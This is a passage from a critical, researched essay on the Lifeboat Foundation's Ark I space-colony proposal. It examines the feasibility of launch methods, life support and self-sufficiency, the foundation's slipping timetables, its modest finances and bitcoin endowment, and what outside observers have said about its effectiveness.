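The WaveRider would not solve the launch problem. It is a craft that glides on its own shock wave, and Dickey and colleagues credit it with ten times the lift-to-drag ratio of conventional hypersonic designs, which is hard to believe. *Hypersonic Vehicle Design*, an engineering reference page, shows that most real vehicles fall below a limit given by a formula from the aerodynamicist Dietrich Küchemann. At ten times the speed of sound, that limit is about 5. Waveriders can do somewhat better, but a tenfold improvement would mean a ratio of 50, which is typical of a good sailplane. Gliding well also helps mainly on the way down, and Dickey and colleagues describe no engine that would get the craft into orbit.

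Doehring thinks that large-scale settlement will eventually need something other than rockets. He rates the alternatives on NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness, where 9 means proven in flight:

| Launch method | How it would work | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Space gun | Fires rugged cargo from a barrel | 6 |
| Space plane | Flies to space on wings | 6 |
| Mass driver | Accelerates a vehicle along a magnetic track, perhaps up a mountain | 4 |
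| Space elevator | Lifts cargo up a cable more than 35,000 km long | 3 |
| Tethers | A spinning station catches a plane at the edge of space | 2 |

The top two ratings are generous. Doehring's examples are a gun that fired a projectile to 180 kilometres and SpaceShipOne, a private plane that reached 100 kilometres in 2004. Both came straight back down. Staying in orbit takes a sideways speed of about 27,000 kilometres an hour, which is much harder to reach than the altitude. The mass driver is more promising for cargo. Most of a rocket's fuel goes into lifting the rest of its fuel, so a track that supplied half the final speed would save much more than half the fuel. But building the track would be a huge project, and launch costs have since fallen sharply because of reusable rockets.

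### Air, water and food

Even if builders could get the station into orbit, it would need closed-loop life support to be self-sustaining. Such a system recycles air, water and waste into breathable air, drinking water and food.

Biosphere 2, whose failure Scott Aaronson cited as an argument against the ark, is the best-known attempt. Eight people spent two years among its farms and miniature ecosystems, starting in 1991. Oxygen fell until managers had to pump more in, mainly because microbes in the rich soil were consuming it. The concrete also absorbed carbon dioxide that plants would have turned back into oxygen. In *Space Settlement Basics*, Globus says that needing one major refill "isn't too bad" for a first try and calls the project a remarkable engineering achievement. He has a point, since a second attempt could have used less fertile soil and sealed the concrete. But an ark could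 not count on a refill, and its designers might discover another such reaction only after the ark was sealed.

Later systems have done better. In 2017 and 2018, crews of four took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed facility in Beijing, for a total of 370 days. The facility recycled about 98% of its materials. NASA reported in 2023 that the International Space Station could recover 98% of its water, though nearly all its food still comes from Earth.

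Even a station that recycled nearly everything would need large supplies from outside. If each resident needs five kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day, 1,000 residents need about 1,800 tonnes a year. Recycling 95% of that would leave the station 90 tonnes short each year, and recycling 98% would leave it 36 tonnes short. Asteroids could supply much of this, but only if the colony could keep mining ships running. Dickey and colleagues warn that asteroids may not contain enough nitrogen to avoid the need for major supplies from Earth.

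The Ark I page's list of resources includes "Self-sufficient space habitat designed", a 2007 article from the magazine *COSMOS*. The article describes another team's lunar habitat and doesn't show that the problem had been solved, though its title might give readers that impression. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. James Chartres* quotes the article at length. In it, Chartres, an Australian aerospace engineer, presented a design that is almost certainly Luna Gaia, which he and 31 other participants in a summer program had worked on the year before. International Space University's *Luna Gaia* (2006) describes a base for 11 or 12 people who would stay for 18 to 36 months. The magazine reported that the habitat would make astronauts 90 to 95% self-sufficient. That would be very useful at a base with supply ships, but it isn't enough for a refuge that has to survive without resupply.

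Growing the food would also take a lot of power. Globus, Arora and colleagues allow 50 square metres of intensive farm per person, which Ark I's wheels could easily hold, and 60 kilowatts per person, most of it for artificial light. For 1,000 residents that is 60 megawatts, about 750 times what the space station's solar arrays provide. Four reactors could produce it. Getting rid of the heat is harder, because a station can only radiate it into space, whereas a nuclear aircraft carrier can release it into the sea. With radiators that perform like the space station's, Ark I would need more than a quarter of a square kilometre of them to shed 60 megawatts, before counting the reactors' own waste heat.

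### Spare parts and nanotechnology

Machinery is a greater obstacle than food because, unlike plants, it does not reproduce. Globus wrote in his draft book that early colonies "inevitably will require frequent resupplying" with things such as computer chips and specialised components. Doehring agrees about the early stages, singling out nuclear reactors as extremely complicated machines. He writes that habitats will become truly self-sufficient only when people can make the most complicated components in space. *Critique of A City on Mars*, in which members of the National Space Society answer a sceptical book about settlement, concedes that construction of an independent settlement may not start for 100 years.

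When Space N Stuff asked how the arks would store enough replacement parts, Klien said that self-sustaining technology would need at least the "primitive beginnings" of nanotechnology, which could stop a ship from wearing out and later clear plagues and fallout from the Earth. He thought developing this early nanotechnology would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but that others would pay. He expected the foundation to take ten years to "just slightly adjust" the results for use on a space station.

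The plan depends on a technology that still does not exist. Klien pointed out that people had spent over a billion dollars on nanotechnology that year, but most such money went to fine powders, coatings and electronics, which do not lead directly to a machine that can rebuild a reactor.

Timing is a worse problem. The foundation wanted an ark chiefly because it expected molecular nanotechnology to become a weapon, but the ark could not maintain itself until that technology existed. The danger would therefore arrive before the ark was ready, and Klien himself estimated that the adjustments would take years. The colony's 1,000 people would also have to share a sealed space with the kind of machines they were meant to escape.

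Less exotic manufacturing might meet some of the needs. Space Settlement Progress' *Pioneering the growth of space settlements* describes a 2026 proposal to build a rotating station from material made out of plants grown in orbit. The station would be 320 metres across, slightly wider than Ark I's wheels. A colony with this ability could replace its own walls and furniture, but it would still need chips, bearings and reactor fuel.

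### Are 1,000 people enough?

A colony of 1,000 people could probably maintain a healthy gene pool for a long time. A population loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variation per generation, where N is in effect the number of people who contribute equally to the next generation. If N is 500, the colony would lose about 4% in 1,000 years. Frozen eggs and sperm could make up for that. The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended about 40,000 people for a starship voyage lasting several generations, partly so that the population could recover from a disaster on the way.

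A correspondent told the Lifeboat Foundation that, according to a NASA study, a colony would need hundreds of thousands of people to support any kind of industry. In its *Supplemental FAQ*, the foundation replied that the study must have assumed out-of-date technology, and that in theory stem cells and robots would be enough to start a colony, though nobody has built such robots.

Jean-Marc Salotti, a French engineer, reached a far lower figure in 2020. He compared the hours of work a settlement on Mars would require with the hours its people could supply, and estimated that 110 settlers could survive. But his settlers could fall back on simple technology and local materials. Ark I's residents would suffocate without advanced technology, and they would have no ground to dig in.

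Dickey and colleagues make the task even harder by promising that each wheel could survive "indefinitely" if the rest of the station were destroyed. Its 250 people, including children and the old, would then have to maintain a reactor, a farm and a hull on their own. Chrysalis, a recent design for a starship that would be beyond help for centuries, would carry 1,000 people, plus or minus 500, about the same as Ark I. According to Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025), it is 58 kilometres long.

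### A refuge that trades with Earth

Many of the advantages that Dickey and colleagues claim for Ark I's orbit come from being close to Earth. Supplies are hours away, tourists can visit, and the colony can support itself by selling goods and energy to Earth. These are good reasons to put a business there, but the traffic would keep the colony exposed to Earth's dangers, and if Earth became uninhabitable, the colony would lose both its customers and its suppliers. Klien told Space N Stuff that "consumerism will not die alongside our planet", but trade among residents would not replace reactor parts imported from Earth.

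The foundation's solution is to move the arks farther away as the project progresses, which would bring back the shielding problem. Globus and Strout calculate that at 1,000 kilometres above the equator, even a tonne of plastic per square metre leaves a dose of 425 millisieverts a year, over 20 times their limit. Beyond the Earth's magnetic field, settlers would need six or seven tonnes of plastic or water per square metre, or ten to eleven of lunar soil. The builders would have to add millions of tonnes to a station they could otherwise have launched from Earth.

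Staying in the same orbit is not safe either, because at 400 kilometres traces of atmosphere slow a spacecraft down. The International Space Station needs regular boosts from its engines to stay up. Globus, Arora and colleagues suggested an orbit of about 600 kilometres for the first Kalpana One partly to avoid this drag. If supplies of propellant stopped, Ark I's residents would have to find more or eventually fall back to Earth.

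## How far did the foundation get?

The foundation has not built any part of Ark I, and nothing suggests that it ever tested one. In 2002, however, it had a timetable, summarised in Space N Stuff's first interview with Klien, that ended with people living in orbit. The timetable on its website in January 2026 had much the same stages, with new dates.

| Stage | 2002 timetable | Timetable in January 2026 |
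|---|---|---|
| Educate the public and encourage space technology | By 2004 | By 2030 |
| Develop self-sustaining technology | In full swing by 2010 | Continuing, with a focus on nanotechnology, by 2035 |
| First colony | Start a company by 2018 to put it in orbit | Encourage corporations to build one or more by 2040 |
| Free enterprise in space | By 2020 | No equivalent |

In a little more than 23 years, the foundation pushed back the colony stage by 22 years, so it is almost as far away as it was at the start. The foundation's planned role has also shrunk. In 2002 it planned to finish developing the technology and then launch the company. Now it would "help complete" the technology by offering prizes for solving particular bottlenecks, and it expects its supporters to start some of the corporations that build colonies.

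The first timetable was never realistic. It allowed about two years between founding the company and moving people in, whereas the International Space Station, which usually has a crew of seven, took 13 years to assemble. When the interviewer asked whether 2020 would be too late to escape terrorism, Klien said it would be "a close call".

### The design that has "begun"

The design did not advance steadily either. Its fourth phase, "technical credibility", was under way in August 2002. In February 2003 Klien told Space N Stuff that his group had "nearly completed" it and would present the work on the website within a month. If this phase was meant to show that the station would work, it failed. The Ark I page has correct figures for artificial gravity but lacks basic information such as the width of the wheels.

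Doehring writes in the program document that the foundation "has begun design on Ark I". He probably wrote this in 2010 or later, since he mentions the US Air Force operating the X-37, a small space plane that first reached orbit that year. If so, the design was still beginning at least seven years after it had supposedly become almost credible. The foundation's home page had the same sentence in January 2026.

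The most likely explanation is that Dickey, who had a full-time job elsewhere, did most of the work early on and nobody took it much further. The foundation has been slow to update the text. Just after announcing that design has begun, the foundation offers its support to Bigelow Aerospace, which made inflatable space habitats. Bigelow got one small module onto the International Space Station in 2016, but laid off its entire staff in March 2020.

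In *Speaking of Space Settlements* (2008), the blogger flyingsinger called Ark I "nowhere near practical implementation", but added that people have to start with ideas and designs. The blogger hoped to see the station in Orbiter, a spaceflight simulator for home computers, and planned to ask whether any of its volunteer developers would model it.

The foundation's blog has since carried news of a station that is much further along than Ark I. Lifeboat Foundation's *Private Starlab space station moves into ‘full-scale development’ ahead of 2028 launch* (2025) relays the announcement that Starlab, a commercial research station, had passed its preliminary design review, in which engineers must show that a design is sound enough to develop in detail. Starlab would have a volume of 340 cubic metres, about that of two of Ark I's standard rooms with three-metre ceilings.

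Other advocates of large settlements have not got much further than Lifeboat. In June 2026, half a century after the Stanford torus, the National Space Society started an open-source project to design a rotating settlement, after more than a year of preparation by its committees. According to Space Settlement Progress' *National Space Society announces Rotating Space Settlement Design Project*, one possible result is a detailed engineering design for a cylinder 500 metres across. The lack of detailed engineering is therefore a weakness of the whole field. But the society treats the work as still to be done, whereas in 2003 Klien described his as nearly finished.

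### A billionaire and a launch contest

Klien had hoped for a rich backer. At the end of the 2002 interview he said he would fly to England in two weeks to meet an unnamed "multibillionaire", and that he expected the project to gain momentum within a year or two. When he was asked about the foundation's sponsors in an interview six months later, he did not mention the meeting. The foundation's income over the following years shows no sign of a billionaire's money, though the meeting may have taken place.

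He did report some smaller successes. More than 50 companies were offering discounts to members, and IBM, Microsoft and Sun would match their employees' donations. The matching was only a limited endorsement, because companies with such schemes usually let employees choose among many charities.

Klien also said that the foundation was considering requests for grants to advance space technology. The leading candidate was a contest to build small electromagnetic launchers that would boost gliders, like a model version of the mass driver. This was a sensible idea for a small charity, since models are cheap and launch costs were one of the main obstacles to the ark. It is unclear whether the contest took place. One of the foundation's goals for 2030 is still to create contests like the X Prize, the $10 million competition for private spaceflight.

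### Half a million dollars

Ashlee Vance reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that by the end of 2011 the foundation had raised a total of a little over $500,000 from individuals and corporate matching schemes, and that most of it had gone to "supporting conferences and publishing papers". The total averages about $50,000 a year, which fits the foundation's tax filings from 2007 to 2011.

The filings show a slightly different picture of the spending. In 2010 the foundation received about $36,000 in donations. It paid $25,000 to independent contractors and $6,500 in rent, but only about $100 for printing. The contractors may have worked on papers and conferences. Two of the three accomplishments the foundation listed for the year were a $4,000 website design and $600 of educational videos.

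Klien does not seem to have grown rich from the foundation. According to the 2010 filing, he worked 60 hours a week without pay. According to the next one, he received $29,800, which was most of the foundation's $50,200 in revenue but a modest salary for a full-time president. A critic who looked through the filings for 2007 to 2009 noticed nothing obviously wrong with the expenses.

These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a space habitat. The International Space Station cost more than $100 billion. Globus and his colleagues quote a future launch price of $140 a kilogram. At that price, the foundation's first $500,000 would have put about 3.6 tonnes into orbit, roughly a fifth of one resident's share of their lightest, unshielded station. Launching a station for 1,500 people would cost up to $4 billion, not including the station itself. That equals up to 80,000 years of donations at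 $50,000 a year.

Lack of money explains why the foundation hasn't built Ark I, but not why the design still has such large gaps. Design work costs much less than construction, and summer study programs produced both the Stanford torus and Luna Gaia. With $50,000 a year and hundreds of advisers, the foundation could have commissioned a structural analysis or run a student design competition.

### The bitcoin fund

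The foundation's best chance of becoming rich came in March 2013, when it started an endowment fund in bitcoin. It did so in response to the banking crisis in Cyprus, where the terms of an international rescue cost large depositors much of their savings. Brian Cartmell, an internet entrepreneur, pledged 500 bitcoins to match other people's gifts. The fund was worth almost $40,000 that month, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Press Releases* (2013). In early April, *Fast Company* put the gifts and pledges at $72,000.

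By November the figure was $500,000. Nearly all of the increase came from bitcoin's price, which had risen from about $60 to more than $700 in the eight months since Cartmell made his pledge, although Lifeboat Foundation's *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars* (2013) attributes it to the pledge itself. The total probably included the coins Cartmell had promised, whether or not he had handed them over.

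In *World's first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars* (2013), the Lifeboat Foundation said it wanted the fund to support cryptography projects, because a "1984-like world" could give governments the power to do terrible things. The fund was not for space colonies. The foundation also released a free Windows program that creates bitcoin addresses beginning with chosen letters, such as "1Lifeboat". On the fund's own page, *Bitcoin Endowment Fund*, the foundation invites readers to suggest how to spend the money.

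The foundation eventually received over 1,100 bitcoins, according to *Lifeboat Foundation's donations are a blast from crypto past*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Protos. At the price bitcoin reached in October 2025, about $126,000, that many coins would have been worth nearly $140 million. That sum would not have bought a space station, but it could have paid a team of engineers for decades.

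It is unclear how much of its cryptocurrency the foundation kept. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* reports that the wallets listed on the foundation's website were almost empty, while the other article, apparently the later one, says the foundation still has significant holdings. Both could be true, because Protos also found that the foundation often moved coins between its own addresses. It may also have sold many of them when they were worth far less.

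Tax filings would help settle the question, but Protos says the foundation last filed any in 2016. The Internal Revenue Service automatically revokes a charity's tax exemption after three years without a filing, and it put the foundation on its revocation list in 2020. The foundation has evidently regained its exemption, because Gudsy, an online directory of nonprofits, lists it as tax-exempt with a ruling date of August 2024. But the gap in filings covers years in which any remaining bitcoins would have risen enormously in value.

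### Stories, gliders and conferences

The foundation has spent some money on space, though on a much smaller scale than Ark I. In 2013 it presented the Lifeboat to the Stars award, a $1,000 prize for science fiction that helps readers understand interstellar travel. In 2018 it paid for Teachers in Space, an educational nonprofit, to fly three classroom experiments on Perlan II, a glider designed for the stratosphere. Perlan II has climbed to about 23 kilometres, less than 6% of the altitude of Ark I's planned orbit.

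In late 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $25,000. Its appeal included a 14-point summary of current activities, among them an anthology of stories and essays about the future, a redesigned website and tours for visitors to Austin, where Klien lives. The summary doesn't mention Ark I or the Space Habitats program. This is strong evidence that little was happening on either, since an organisation asking for money has good reason to mention progress on its best-known plan.

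The longest item is about conferences. The foundation says it supported "countless" conferences that year, but for most it records only that its advisory board members spoke there. It gave away tickets to a few and cooperated on World Futures Day, a 24-hour online conversation. At least three events were about settling or developing space, including the International Space Development Conference, but far more were about ageing and longevity.

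### What outsiders thought

In a July 2010 *New York Times* article about the foundation, Vance quoted Sonia Arrison, a writer on its advisory board, who called it "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". Arrison had no obvious reason to belittle a group she had joined, and the filing for that year supports her description. In his *Businessweek* article the following year, Vance wrote that it was "unclear how far along any of these projects is".

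Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, was much harsher in 2011. He called the foundation "spectacularly ineffectual" and said that it seemed to have only a discussion list with occasional arguments and some boards where nothing happened. He thought it was effective only at raising money and giving Klien a high profile. Loosemore was attacking Klien personally in the same article, and he overlooked the foundation's publications. He also exaggerated its success at raising money, since $50,000 a year is not much for a group with so many famous names. But he was right that the boards had produced little beyond documents, at least for Ark I.

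More than a decade later, Protos reached a similar conclusion, noting that the foundation claimed to be working on several shields and on space habitats but had not publicly shared any proof of development. This is slightly unfair, because the program documents are public and some contain real work, such as Doehring's survey of launch methods, which is a useful introduction to the subject. But none of the documents shows that anyone has started to build anything.

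### The case for a small foundation

In its defence, the foundation has always expected other people to do most of the work. Klien said in 2002 that others would pay for nanotechnology, and the first goal in both timetables is to educate the public. Doehring writes that Ark I will "serve as an impetus" to improve access to space. On this view, the design is meant to inspire, and critics who ask for hardware misunderstand its purpose.

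By that standard the foundation has done somewhat better. By February 2003 it had received press coverage in seven languages. Its blog has published nearly 150,000 posts, although many of them, like the one on Starlab, pass on other people's news. It gave seed funding to *Goodnight Moon Base*, a children's book about living on the Moon, which has since raised the rest of its money. Teachers in Space later received $1 million from Jeff Bezos, according to the foundation's appeal. In both cases a small gift may have helped a project attract larger ones, but either project could have succeeded without Lifeboat.

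It is harder to find any effect on the technology an ark would need. Launch costs have fallen sharply, mainly because of SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded for his own reasons in the same year that Lifeboat was founded. Private companies are also developing space stations, but they plan to sell research time and accommodation to customers on Earth. There is no evidence that Ark I influenced any of these companies. The defence also fits the current timetable much better than the original one, in which the foundation was to start the company that would launch the first colony.

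### Is Ark I still a plan?

In January 2026, the foundation's home page still listed Space Habitats as one of 12 current programs, with the stated purpose of providing "a backup plan for human civilization". The page describes the LifeShield Bunkers program as a complement to Space Habitats. The foundation imagines families raising and educating children in a large bunker, which is close to what it wanted from Ark I. On the Ark I page, the foundation still describes the station as "an ongoing program" and invites suggestions.

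*What Is the Lifeboat, Anyway?*, a recent essay on the foundation's website, argues that Earth is damaged but still afloat, and that people who plan to evacuate may stop trying to repair it. According to the essay, the foundation "is not building exits", and its work on space habitats and other subjects is meant to keep civilisation stable. The author used generative AI to write the essay, and it may not be official policy. It is hard to reconcile with the Ark I page, where the station's whole purpose is to save people if Earth becomes uninhabitable.

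The essay recommends going into space for materials and energy. It predicts that asteroid mining will relieve shortages on Earth, and that solar power stations in orbit will supply clean electricity while the planet recovers. This argument is much closer to Gerard O'Neill's case for space settlement than to the one that led Klien to set up the foundation.
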